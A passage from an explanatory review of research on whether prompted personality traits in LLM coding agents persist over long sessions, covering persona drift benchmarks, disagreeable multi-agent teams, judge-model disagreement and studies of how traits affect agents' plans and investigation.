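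Paul was also much closer to the default assistant than Gaston or Lestat was, because his persona was an AI agent that helped a user. The conversations with the fictional characters were several times longer than those with Paul.

Both changes could happen in one run. In an invented example, an agent told to be cautious starts out testing a share of its edits 40 percentage points higher than the default agent's. After a hundred steps with the instruction in place, the difference has shrunk to 25 points. Then the session restarts, the harness drops the instruction, and within a few routine steps the difference is close to zero. Resending the instruction would restore roughly the 25-point difference, but not the 15 points lost while the instruction was still in place.

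The visible conversation doesn't include the system prompt, so a developer can't tell from it which kind of loss has occurred. The developer has to check the requests that the harness sent, which Claude Code can save to a folder, according to Anthropic. If the line about caution is missing from them, the harness needs fixing. If the line is still there at step 100 but the agent has stopped testing its edits, the cause must be the rest of the context, the task or the model.

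## The view that working context changes the agent's manner early

According to a third view, code, tool results and task messages change an agent's manner within the first few dozen steps, even when the personality instruction stays in place, and later steps change it little further. The main evidence is *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that appeared in May 2026 and grew considerably in later versions.

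Ding and colleagues tested whether the manner models get from training, rather than an induced trait, lasts through hours of coding. Drift in their results therefore means movement away from the default assistant, the opposite of reversion. The results bear on induced traits only indirectly. If a working context can change a manner that came from training, it might also change one that came from a prompt.

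### Questions put to a copied session

Volunteers donated records of their own work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The main record is a Claude Code session using Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps. Ding and colleagues count every user or assistant message as a step, so there are fewer model outputs than steps.

Like Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the researchers asked their questions in copies of the record. They cut each copy at a chosen step, gave a model the text up to that point, and added a question unrelated to the work. They also asked the same model the question after filler text with the same length and pattern of turns but no task, because any long text might change how a model answers.

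The text before each question was about 30,000 characters long, or very roughly 7,000 to 10,000 tokens, so a model tested at step 8,800 received only a small part of the session up to that point.

The 25 questions covered the model's identity, experiences, tastes, relationship with the user and view of itself as a programmer. The main results use the five questions on the last topic, such as "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3 and was shown only the question and the answer. An answer scores 3 if it is fully in the assistant's manner, with the usual hedge about being an AI, and 0 if it makes a firm first-person claim with no hedge.

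One question was about the model's favourite programming language. After filler, Sonnet 4.5 began its answer with "I don't have personal preferences or favorites in the way humans do" and scored 3. At step 4,794 of the coding session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant" and scored 0.

The drift gap at step t is the difference between the two average scores:

Δ(t) = average over questions of [score after filler − score after the session]

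A positive gap means the model sounded less like the default assistant after real work than after filler. Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after real work, a gap of 0.83. Like the trait effect E(t), the gap compares two versions of a model at the same point, but these versions differ in the text in their context, and neither has an induced trait.

### Twenty-three models, one transcript

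In April and early May 2026, Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from 10 organisations on the main session, nearly all of them at 12 points between step 100 and step 8,800. The average gaps ranged from −0.15 to +1.00, and 17 of the 23 were at least 0.30, the level that the study treats as notable drift. Seven of the models show the range:

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Drift gap |
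|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (one point only) | 2.40 | 1.40 | +1.00 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | +0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither the developer nor whether a model reasons before answering predicted the size of the gap. Anthropic's models alone ranged from −0.05 to +0.83.

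A gap near zero can mean that a model kept the assistant's manner in both conditions, as Llama 3.3 70B did, or that it had little room to score lower. Opus 4.1 scored below 1 even after filler, so it was already giving personal, unhedged answers. The top of the scale describes one idea of how an assistant should talk about itself, and several of these models don't talk that way to begin with.

The gap also depended on the kind of question. Among six models that drifted and had data from all 12 points, it was +0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user and +0.61 for the programming questions, but only +0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?", so the models' manner changed while their account of what they were stayed largely the same.

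Two checks make it less likely that the procedure produced the gap. Every question came with a sentence asking the model to set the coding task aside, which might have made the answers chattier. When the researchers removed that sentence for Sonnet 4.5 late in the session, the gap was still large, at +1.18. They also counted features of 600 Sonnet 4.5 answers without a judge, including hedging phrases, length and paragraph breaks. The answers that the judge scored as drifted tended to be longer, with more breaks and more phrases like "I find". So the texts do differ, but paragraph breaks contributed most to the main pattern, and they reflect layout as much as character.

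### How early the change comes

To find when the gap appears, Ding and colleagues tested four Anthropic models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps, with 25 answers per condition at each point. Six of those points are shown here:

| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| 5 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.80 | −0.08 |
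| 100 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | +0.72 | +0.76 | +0.92 | +0.12 |
| 1,500 | +0.84 | +0.60 | +0.80 | −0.12 |

In the three models that drifted, most of the gap had appeared by step 25. In Sonnet 4.5 it was there at step 1, when the context held little more than the opening message, so a long build-up of code and tool results cannot have caused it in that model. The confidence intervals for these three models extend about 0.4 either side of each figure, so a slow further rise, such as Sonnet 4.5's from 0.68 to 0.84, could be real or noise.

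Later versions of the study added more sessions, 57 in total from 29 people, including manuscript writing and other document work. The mean gap in this larger set was +0.165, equivalent to about one answer in six scoring a point lower than it would have after filler. The gap was present in the first tenth of the sessions and slightly smaller later on, whereas gradual erosion would have widened it.

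It is also considerably smaller than the 23-model average of about 0.44 on the main session. The two sets of results differ in both models and sessions, so we can't tell which explains the gap, but the main session's figures should not be taken to represent coding work in general.

In September 2026, Ding and colleagues tested newer models on a subset of the sessions. Anthropic's Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20, larger than any in the spring panel. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-6 was near zero, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell between them. Evidently, not all newer models hold their manner better, and the choice of model seems to matter far more than whether the agent is at step 100 or step 1,000.

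The evidence that the change comes early is much stronger than the evidence that length adds little. Once a session had passed 30,000 characters, a model tested at a later point read a different stretch of the work, but no more text. The flat results therefore mean that work from late in a session affects a model's manner about as much as work from early in it. They don't measure the effect of a context growing to ten or twenty times 30,000 characters, as an agent's context often does before compaction.

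### Compaction leaves the gap in place

If the working text causes the change, one might expect removing that text to undo it. Ding and colleagues compared the gap before and after 169 compactions and found almost no change (a mean of −0.03). In an earlier analysis of the main session, the gap rose about as often as it fell across five compactions and four Anthropic models.

In the main session, the second measurement came 100 steps after the compaction. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had developed most of their gap within the first 25 steps of the session, so compaction could have briefly restored the default manner without the measurement detecting it. A reset that lasts twenty steps is of little use to someone using the agent, but whether one occurred matters for explaining the gap. A gap that never closed would suggest that the summary itself carries the manner forward, while one that closed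 and reopened would mean that each new stretch of work produces the manner again.

### What the reminder does

Ding and colleagues also tried to restore the default manner with a 78-token reminder, placed in the conversation just before the question. The reminder contained a statement that began "You are an AI assistant. You don't have aesthetic preferences" and a short example in which a user asks for a list of files and the assistant replies with only the command.

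Scores rose close to the maximum on nearly all 23 models. For the four Anthropic models, the researchers also put the same statement about identity in the system prompt instead:

| Model | After filler | After the session | Session, statement in system prompt | Session, reminder before the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
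| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.73 | 2.88 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.50 | 2.77 |

As a control, the researchers inserted only the file-listing example, and the answers stayed at the drifted level. The sentence about preferences therefore made the difference, since interrupting the session with an unrelated exchange was not enough.

But that sentence nearly gives the model the answers. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally decline to name the most beautiful kind of code. With the reminder, scores also rose well above the models' starting points. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler and 3.00 with the reminder, and Opus 4.1's score rose by almost two points even though it had not drifted. Ding and colleagues accept that the reminder makes models more compliant in general and doesn't specifically correct drift. They also found that restating the same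 content around the conversation worked equally well on the questions, so they claim no advantage for the reminder over ordinary repetition.

On Sonnet 4.5, the reminder still had an effect after 20 short exchanges, such as "run the tests" followed by "done". All five answers scored 3, as before. Those exchanges contain very little that could displace the reminder.

The system prompt column may be the study's most useful result on induced traits, because it tests the closest thing in the study to a trait. Adding a line at the start of the context about how the model should regard itself had a large effect on answers at points throughout a long session, raising Sonnet 4.5 from 0.83 to 2.57. That supports the second view, that traits hold while the instruction stays in place. The support is limited because the line directly addressed the subject of the questions, whereas a trait instruction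 such as "Be cautious" gives a model much less guidance on whether to test a particular edit. The published averages also combine all 12 points, so they can't show whether the line had less effect at step 8,800 than at step 100.

### Broken formats and better tool calls

In one test of practical consequences, Ding and colleagues asked for a single shell command with no introduction or formatting, and a script checked whether the reply complied. Four Anthropic models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after a real session than after filler. Their replies were also longer, typically by a factor of 1.5 to 10. Models from other companies did not show this problem.

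The effect depended on how much freedom the required format left the model. When the instruction allowed only "yes" or "no", or an exact piece of structured data, the session did not change the length of Sonnet 4.6's replies. When the instruction asked for one sentence, the replies stayed short, but their subject shifted to that of the session.

These failures probably don't come from the same change as the answers about favourite languages. Opus 4.1 had no drift gap on the questions, yet its replies to the command request were typically 7 to 10 times as long after real work as after filler. Even where both replies followed the format, those after real work were several times longer. A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that a model that has just read a real project may write a long command to fit it, whereas after filler there is nothing to work on and a trivial command will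 do. Either way, a developer whose software expects a bare command has a problem, but a longer command is not evidence that the model's character has changed.

The tool-call test gave the opposite result. The researchers cut the main session at 25 places where the agent was about to use a tool, and asked three models to produce the next call. The models read either the last 3,000 or so tokens of the actual session, or an equally long extract from a GPT model's session on another task. Ding and colleagues then scored how well the arguments of the call, such as file names and commands, matched what the agent had really done. All three models did better with the actual session:

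| Model | Gain, usable pairs only | Gain, all places, failed calls counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.147 | +0.105 |
| Mistral Small | +0.189 | +0.070 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.216 | +0.139 |

The first column leaves out places where either version failed to produce a valid call. With failures included, only Kimi's gain is statistically significant.

Retained task information explains this result better than drift does, although the first version of the study presented it as a case in which drift helps. Only the extract from the actual session contains the files and commands that the next call needs. The results for Sonnet 4.6 fit this explanation. The average gain was +0.324 when the earlier work and the next call were the same type of task and +0.024 when they were not, though these averages come from only seven and ten pairs. The later version of the study acknowledges that the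 comparison does not isolate drift, since the two extracts differ in subject as well as manner.

A further test on fresh tasks found no consistent harm. On one task, Sonnet 4.6 at first seemed to take 5.6 times as long per turn after reading the session, but over three trials it was slightly faster. So the study found no clear case in which a change of manner altered an agent's actions.

### How much depends on the judge

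Five judge models scored answers from the larger set of sessions, and their scores differed on whether the mean gap was positive or negative. This is a serious problem for an average as small as +0.165, because the choice of judge can determine whether real work seems to move models away from the assistant's manner or towards it.

Differences in strictness alone cannot explain the reversed sign. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judge models with human markers on student essays, and found that the models' average marks ranged from 30 points above the humans' to 189 points below on a 1,000-point scale. The harshest was Sonnet 4.6, the main judge in the drift study. But if a judge marks every answer down by the same amount, the gap between the scores stays the same. The sign can reverse only if judges disagree about which answers sound more like an assistant. For example, one judge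 might penalise any stated preference, while another might allow a preference for Python that comes with practical reasons.

Averaging more judges doesn't necessarily help either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges that were each reasonably consistent still disagreed substantially with one another, and that using several could add variability. The paper studied safety ratings, but the assistant's manner is at least as open to interpretation.

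The large gaps on the main session are better supported. When GPT-5 rescored 190 answers from 19 of the panel's models, the mean gap was +0.32, the same as with Sonnet 4.6, though the two judges gave the same score to only 61% of the answers. With five answers per condition, the judges disagreed on the direction of Haiku 4.5's drift, but with 125 per condition both found a positive gap (+0.90 and +0.82). A sample of five can mislead even when the judges agree. Both gave DeepSeek V3 a gap of −1.00 in the small sample and about +0.5 in the larger one.

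### Another model's words

Sonnet 4.5 wrote the messages in the main session, and the other 22 models in the panel read them as their own. Part of the gap may therefore come from Sonnet 4.5's way of talking carrying over, though this can't explain all of it, since Sonnet 4.5 drifted too. The panel doesn't show how far GPT-5 or Llama would drift after a long session of their own.

Unrelated real sessions shifted the agent's manner about as much as the session under test did, so the cause can't be specific to one project or to the history the agent and its user share. It could be something common to most working sessions, such as a user who wants results and an assistant who gives direct opinions on technical choices.

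The filler could also explain the gap, since it is strange text for a model to read. If text without a task makes models more formal, they will appear to have drifted after any real session, even if the session did not change their usual manner. A better baseline would be how each model answers with no earlier conversation, or after a long, meaningful text that is not a work session. *The Assistant Axis* found that coding kept models' activations within the assistant's range, which is another reason for caution here.

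### What an induced trait might undergo

Even if the central finding holds for models like Haiku 4.5, and a few dozen steps of work change how a model talks, the effect of an induced trait would shrink early only if that work made agents with and without the trait more alike. Ding and colleagues tested only models without an induced trait, so their results don't show whether it does.

The timing of the first measurement would matter a great deal. For example, if an agent were told to be modest about its own opinions, the trait effect might fall by a third in the first 25 steps and then level off. A researcher who measured at steps 100 and 1,000 would report a stable trait, while one who measured at steps 1 and 100 would report fading and might expect it to continue. The symptom scores that Leins and colleagues recorded fell fastest early but kept falling afterwards, which doesn't fit the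 idea that a longer task adds little further change.

The direction of the change also differs from what the first view predicts. When the manner of the work replaces a trait, the agent is more direct and more willing to state opinions than the default assistant. This is not reversion, and a researcher who checked only for the return of phrases like "As an AI" could miss it. Some traits might also seem to last because the work favours them. An agent told to be blunt could still sound blunt at step 500, after the instruction had stopped having any influence, because a long coding session makes the default agent sound blunter too.

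The study did not directly test any of this. It measured how models talk about themselves when someone interrupts their work. Questionnaire answers only weakly tracked behaviour in the records that Zhao and colleagues analysed, so a model that names a favourite language may still test its edits as often as before. A direct test would give a cautious agent and a default one the same kind of repair work, with their full contexts, and compare what they do at steps 1, 5 and 25 as well as after hundreds of steps.

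## The view that the task and the model limit what a trait can change

In the first three views, a trait changes an agent's behaviour at the start and may or may not continue to do so. In the fourth, the trait may never have had much influence on the work. An agent can sound disagreeable throughout a task and still write much the same program as it would without the trait, because the task allows few solutions and the model already tends to work in certain ways.

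The best evidence comes from teams of agents. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) made every agent in a team agreeable or disagreeable and compared its results with those of the same team without the trait.

### Disagreeable teams at work

The researchers induced the trait with seven adjectives at the start of each agent's system prompt. The low-agreeableness version began "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", and the high version used the opposite adjectives. In the coding task, three agents built a game in a shared file, over at most five iterations of planning, discussion and editing. In the research task, five agents worked out a research idea together. In the bargaining task, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a household product.

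To measure how the agents talked, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each part of each message as a question (Q), a disagreement (D), a suggestion (S) or an acknowledgement (A), meaning that the agent accepted a teammate's contribution. Keluskar and colleagues then calculated the share of these acts that kept the discussion open:

φ = (Q + D + S) / (Q + D + S + A)

Without an induced trait, GPT-4o's coding teams had a φ of .44. Acknowledgements made up 56% of their acts, and the teams almost never disagreed. With low agreeableness, φ rose to .93, as acknowledgements fell to 7% and disagreements rose to 45%. A second judge from another model family mostly gave the same labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.67 to 0.81).

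A high φ doesn't always mean hostility. One Claude agent opened a message with "Listen up, you incompetent fool", while GPT-4o's agents were curt but used no hostile language. DeepSeek's teams seldom disagreed openly, but they kept making suggestions and rarely accepted any.

The researchers measured progress in coding and research by counting milestones, a method from *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that also supplied the tasks. A milestone is a loosely defined piece of progress, such as answering five key questions about a research proposal or improving earlier answers to them. A language model follows the run and records which milestones the team reaches. For bargaining, the researchers measured the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

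Each cell shows the result without the trait, then with low agreeableness:

| Model | φ in coding | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Bargaining deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .77, .93 | 12.1, 12.4 | 10.5, 10.8 | 31%, 0% |
| GPT-4o | .44, .93 | 10.9, 9.5 | 10.5, 3.5 | 37%, 1% |
| Grok-3 | .44, .93 | 14.4, 10.9 | 17.0, 11.8 | 0%, 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | .68, .95 | 10.7, 8.8 | 9.7, 5.8 | 18%, 0% |

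(Keluskar and colleagues also give 40% as Claude's bargaining rate without the trait.)

In coding, only Grok-3 of the four models had a statistically significant change in milestones. In research, every model except Claude reached significantly fewer milestones. In bargaining, the three models that had made any deals almost entirely stopped making them.

When the researchers replaced the hostile adjectives with neutral wording such as "direct" and "skeptical of consensus", GPT-4o recovered to 8.9 research milestones and 16% of deals, but Grok-3 and DeepSeek still did much worse at research than without a trait. The adjectives therefore account for only some of the damage.

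### How code might shield the result

Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference between coding and research to what the team has to produce. A program must follow the rules of its programming language and meet its specification, however rudely the agents spoke to one another. The harness also takes only the code from an agent's output, so insults never reach the shared file. A research idea has no such rules. The agents have to agree on a proposal, which they seldom do when they accept almost nothing.

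The bargaining results suggest that whether a trait changes a result may depend less on how structured the output is than on whether the trait affects a choice that decides the result. The bargaining agents also acted through a few fixed commands, to make an offer, accept one or end the negotiation, but this did not protect the results from the trait. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents still moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% without the trait, but they almost never accepted an offer. Agreeableness directly affects the choice to accept, and the result depends entirely on that choice.

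In the billing example, the tests pass or fail whatever the agent's tone, so a cautious engineer and a default one might end up with the same repair. But the programming language doesn't determine how many edits the agent tests or whether it copies a file before deleting it, and in some experiments traits do change plans and tool calls. Structured output could therefore limit a trait's effect on the final code without limiting its effect on how the agent works. A developer who asks for caution usually cares about both.

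### How strong the coding result is

The coding result, no significant change in three of four models, is weaker than it sounds. Only Claude's milestones stayed level. Milestones fell by 13% for GPT-4o and 18% for DeepSeek, and both figures are very uncertain. GPT-4o's loss was about half a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.35 standard deviations to a loss of 1.46, so the data are compatible with both no harm and serious harm.

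The contrast between coding and research also comes from only two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Claude kept its milestones in both kinds of work, and Grok-3 lost some in both (24% in coding and about 30% in research). GPT-4o shows the contrast clearly, losing 13% in coding and 66% in research. DeepSeek's contrast is less clear because its coding score without the trait is 10.7 in one set of results and 12.1 in another, and the higher score would raise its coding loss to 27%.

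The proposed mechanism also lacks a direct test. GPT-4o rated the games' code from 1 to 5, and nobody ran the games against hidden tests. The ratings were already near the bottom without the trait. GPT-4o's own code scored 1.0 for quality, so disagreeable agents could not have lowered its score. Most models scored about 2 for whether the code could run. If much of the code barely ran, the need to write working code can hardly have kept the teams on course.

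The results of a small pilot experiment are also hard to reconcile with shielding. It had a single disagreeable agent in an otherwise ordinary coding team. With that agent in second position, Grok-3's milestones fell from 14.2 to 7.1 and DeepSeek's from 12.1 to 5.3, which is worse than when the whole team was disagreeable. Either the milestone counts are very noisy or one disagreeable agent can seriously harm a coding project.

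Keluskar and colleagues also tested high and low levels of conscientiousness and openness in coding. Conscientiousness is the closer of the two to caution. Neither trait significantly changed the number of milestones, although DeepSeek's count fell from 10.7 to 6.8 with low conscientiousness. Neither affected φ the way low agreeableness did, but φ measures how readily agents accept one another's ideas, which a careless agent could do as readily as a careful one.

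Even if the coding result is right, it comes from short runs of five iterations. These can include many messages and edits, but the study did not compare the trait's effect early and late in a run. The study supports the claim that a trait can change how an agent talks much more than the results it gets, but it doesn't show whether that gap stays the same over hundreds of steps.

### What happens when tests score the code

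Earlier work on code generation used real tests, though on much smaller tasks. *Personality-Guided Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assigned models personalities from the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people into 16 types, and had them write single Python functions. Without a personality, the model Qwen-Long solved 68.4% of one set of beginner problems. With the same type assigned for every problem, it solved between 65.7% and 68.4%, so no fixed personality helped or did much harm.

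Types with similar totals can still solve different problems. Two of the 16 types each solved 4.5% of the problems that the other did not, which may reflect a difference in approach or chance variation between runs.

The pass rate rose to 80.8% when GPT-4o chose a personality for each problem, but this isn't strong evidence that traits matter. GPT-4o read each problem before writing a description to suit it, and the description may have included hints that would help with any personality. The personality could also change from one problem to the next, unlike an induced trait that stays fixed through a long task.

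The main evidence against this view comes from *Agents with Feelings?* (Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed, 2026). In the study, teams made up of a planner, an implementer and a reviewer worked on 282 programming problems, with at most three rounds of revision. Each team of agents was given one of 54 combinations of personality and emotion, and hidden tests determined whether its final program was correct. The share of correct programs differed by 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points between the best and worst combinations, depending on the model.

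That gap overstates the effect of a typical trait, because the best and worst of 54 results will differ somewhat by chance alone. The rankings of the combinations were also almost uncorrelated between models (0.05 on average). Models may respond to traits differently, or much of the ranking may be noise.

Averaged across all combinations, high conscientiousness reduced the odds of solving a problem by 8% compared with low conscientiousness. That would lower a team's 35% chance of solving a problem to about 33%. Anger did more harm, lowering a 35% chance to about 30% compared with happiness, but it is an emotion rather than a lasting trait.

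Conscientiousness had a much larger effect on how the teams worked. Highly conscientious teams sent the code back for revision on 75% of problems, compared with 58% for teams low in the trait. Asking for a revision is a decision that adds work, so the trait affected more than how the teams talked, but it didn't lead to better programs. The four models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones might make better use of the extra revisions.

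### Small effects from the first exchange

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap outside coding between models' self-reports and their behavior. The study told 12 models to be agreeable, then gave them a personality questionnaire and a sycophancy test. In the sycophancy test, a model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. An agreeable model should switch to the user's opinion more often.

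The persona strongly changed questionnaire scores (standardised coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4) but barely changed sycophancy (−0.05 to 0.32, depending on the persona's wording). A persona with strong self-control had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game. These tests were short, so the trait cannot have faded over a long context. A researcher who first ran such a test late in a long task could easily conclude that the trait had worn off, when it had never affected the behaviour.

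The effect may depend on whether researchers induce a high or low level of a trait. Developers already train models to be cooperative, so a model told to be agreeable has little to change. Keluskar and colleagues use this to explain why high agreeableness hardly changed how their teams talked, while low agreeableness changed it a great deal. In bargaining, however, high agreeableness raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 37% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 31% to 60% for Claude. A model that has little room to become more agreeable in a chat about code can still have plenty when deciding whether to accept a price.

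### The model's own working habits

A model's default way of working can also limit the effect of an induced trait. Zhao and colleagues found measurable tendencies of this kind in a sample of 27,803 agent runs, which averaged about 34 steps each. A model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing, and other software counted the kinds of words the agent used. This produced 318 features of each run.

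A model might seem to plan a lot only because its harness asks for plans, or because someone mostly tested it on tasks that need them. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the average effect of each task and each harness on every feature and subtracted it. They then kept only features that passed three filters:

- Repetition: when the researchers split a model's runs on one kind of task into two random halves, the two halves had to give similar results. This left 179 features.
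- Consistency across tasks: models that scored high on a feature in one kind of task had to tend to score high in others. This left 118.
- Differences between models: at least 10% of the remaining variation had to lie between models, not between runs of the same model. This left 79.

Factor analysis, a method for finding features that rise and fall together, reduced these 79 to six factors. Two describe actions. A planful model states what it will do next at almost every step, and a deliberate one analyses each result before it acts. The other four (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist) describe wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most planful model, while GPT-5.1 tended to plan once and then run long batches of commands. The two action factors reappeared whichever of the 12 kinds of task the researchers left out.

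Questionnaire answers barely reflect these habits. The strongest correlation in the expected direction, between planfulness and self-reported conscientiousness, was only 0.12. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at around 0.30.

The factor names should be read with some caution because, on a sample of 56 steps, the annotating model agreed only weakly with a human about what the agent was doing (Cohen's kappa of 0.30 overall and 0.22 for planning). The annotations evidently measure something that differs reliably between models, but it may not be quite what a person would call planning.

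*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) adds evidence from a different method. Its software identified the model behind a coding agent from behavioral clues such as the order of the agent's actions, how it inspected files and whether it tested after an edit. Many of these clues were useful under both harnesses in the study. The cautious engineer's instruction is meant to strengthen the habit of testing after an edit, and models evidently differ in that habit even without an instruction to be cautious.

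The records also contain a hint about length. Zhao and colleagues measured reasoning and planning separately in each third of a run. The table shows how much of the variation in each lay between models:

| Behaviour | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 23% | 17% | 11% |
| Planning | 17% | 16% | 11% |

Late in a run, then, it is harder to tell from these habits which model is running. The models may become more alike as they finish a task, or each model's runs may become more varied. Either would make a late trait effect harder to detect. The habits are also far from fixed, since even in the first third of a run, most of the variation was between runs of the same model.

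### Why a stable default is not proof of resistance

An induced trait may have to overcome these habits, and its effect may eventually fade as the model returns to them. A model that rarely states a plan might follow an instruction to be methodical for a while and then go back to running long batches of commands. A model that already plans at every step would show almost no effect from the same instruction. The same line in a system prompt could then have a large, small or short-lived effect depending on the model, and its effect could change when a developer switches to a newer one. Newer models in the sample tended to plan more (a correlation of 0.42 with release date).

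But this is an inference from how models behave when nobody has induced a trait. A habit can be consistent across tasks and still be easy to change. GPT-5.1 might plan at every step if its system prompt told it to. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, so their results show how a model behaves by default, but not how hard that behavior is to change or how quickly it returns. To find out, a researcher would have to give the same instruction to models with high and low planfulness and measure whether the difference between them shrinks, and whether it comes back as the task goes on.

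## Whether traits reach plans and tool calls

The coding and bargaining results from Keluskar and colleagues suggest that a trait can affect mostly an agent's words in one task and its actions in another. Several studies have scored actions directly: the order in which an agent starts its tasks, how far it investigates a problem, what it enters in a tool call and how much risk it accepts. Most follow the agent for only a few steps.

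### Choosing the next task

Before their 2025 paper, Newsham and Prince had an agent write a schedule for a working day and found that an induced trait significantly changed the plan. The later to-do list experiment tested whether a trait also affects what the agent picks as it works through an existing schedule.

Induced personality changed how GPT-4o prioritised tasks, mostly in the expected direction. With high conscientiousness, it prioritised work such as email, planning and research, and put off exercise and reflection. With low conscientiousness, it put personal time, reading and social media ahead of work. An extraverted version favoured meetings and calls, while an introverted one favoured reading and time alone. The prompts didn't say which tasks to prefer, so the model had to infer what a disorganised or sociable person would do first.

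Without an induced trait, GPT-4o followed the list as written for an average of 53% of its length, but with low conscientiousness it departed from the list almost immediately.

All ten trait prompts changed the order significantly, on all five measures of similarity between the two lists. These changes may not be due to the traits themselves, because any instruction to imagine being someone might make a model stop following the list. The direction of the changes is better evidence, but Newsham and Prince examined it closely for only two traits, conscientiousness and extraversion. Agreeableness and neuroticism had smaller effects, possibly because few of the office tasks on the list were relevant to them. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo rearranged most of the list even without a trait, and adding one made little difference. GPT-4o is also an old model now, so its results show that a trait can affect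 an agent's choices but not how strongly it does so in current systems.

The design also makes late choices hard to interpret. The agent has to complete every item, so a conscientious agent that does its work first has only leisure activities left at the end. If each step were scored separately, the agent would appear to lose its conscientiousness by evening, even though it had followed the trait all day.

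### How far an agent investigates

Deciding whether to keep looking for the cause of a bug is harder than picking an item from a list. In *Trust Over Fear*, the independent researcher WUJI (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 nine debugging and code review problems, all from one AI program of about 3,000 lines. One version of the agent received only the task, while another also had a long system prompt expressing trust in its ability and judgment. A repeat experiment added a third version, whose prompt threatened to replace the agent if it failed. Trust and fear are not personality traits, but these prompts, like personality prompts, are meant to give the agent a lasting tendency, here to investigate thoroughly.

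WUJI counted diagnostic steps, such as opening a file or tracing a code path, and hidden issues, meaning problems that the task description did not mention. The figures are totals over the nine problems, and those for the repeat are averages of five runs:

| | No framing | Trust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: steps | 23 | 42 | – |
| First experiment: hidden issues | 32 | 51 | – |
| Repeat: steps | 27.6 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
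| Repeat: hidden issues | 38.6 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

The trust prompt led to 59% more hidden issues in the first experiment and 25% more in the repeat. The fear prompt did not differ significantly from no framing on any measure. Agents with the trust prompt took significantly more steps than those with the fear prompt, but the difference in hidden issues between the two could be due to chance (p = 0.25).

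The main weakness is that the trust prompt combined statements of trust with a five-step debugging method and a four-level scheme for thinking about problems. An agent that follows a method with more steps will take more steps even without the statements of trust. WUJI acknowledges that the experiments can't separate the effects of these parts, and neither experiment tested the method without the statements of trust.

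The counts in the first experiment also deserve caution. WUJI wrote the trust prompt, chose the problems and decided which issues counted as hidden. The paper reports that the trust agent found 33 issues in total, including 51 hidden ones, which is impossible. It concludes from those totals that trust makes an agent search more deeply but less widely. That trade-off did not recur in the repeat, where the totals add up and the trust agent found more issues of both kinds. The paper also states that the trust agent found more hidden issues in all nine problems, but its figures show a tie in one. The difference is still significant with the tie.

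The runs were short, with two to six steps per problem. The study is reasonable evidence that a long system prompt can change how much an agent investigates, but not that a disposition alone does so, or that the change would last through an afternoon of debugging.

A larger study, *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026), compared how personas and the story in which a task is set affect an agent's investigation. It used three text games with the same structure, in which the agent investigated a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft. At each turn, the agent chose whether to read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move. Three models played 1,890 sessions with ten personas, such as a methodical learner and a sociable one.

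The game's story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Talking made up 29% of GPT-4o's actions in the outbreak game but only 6% in the computer game. Personas still mattered within a game. One model's success rate in the outbreak game ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But the same persona led to different behaviour in different games. Software trained to recognise the ten personas from actions in one game identified 32% of them correctly in that game but only 10.4% in another, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

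The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on the choice of stories and personas, since three similar stories would have produced less variation. The study also had no version without a persona, so it measures differences between personas rather than the effect of a trait. It couldn't detect whether traits faded, because the software cleared the context between the four stages of each game and reminded the agent of its persona in each stage.

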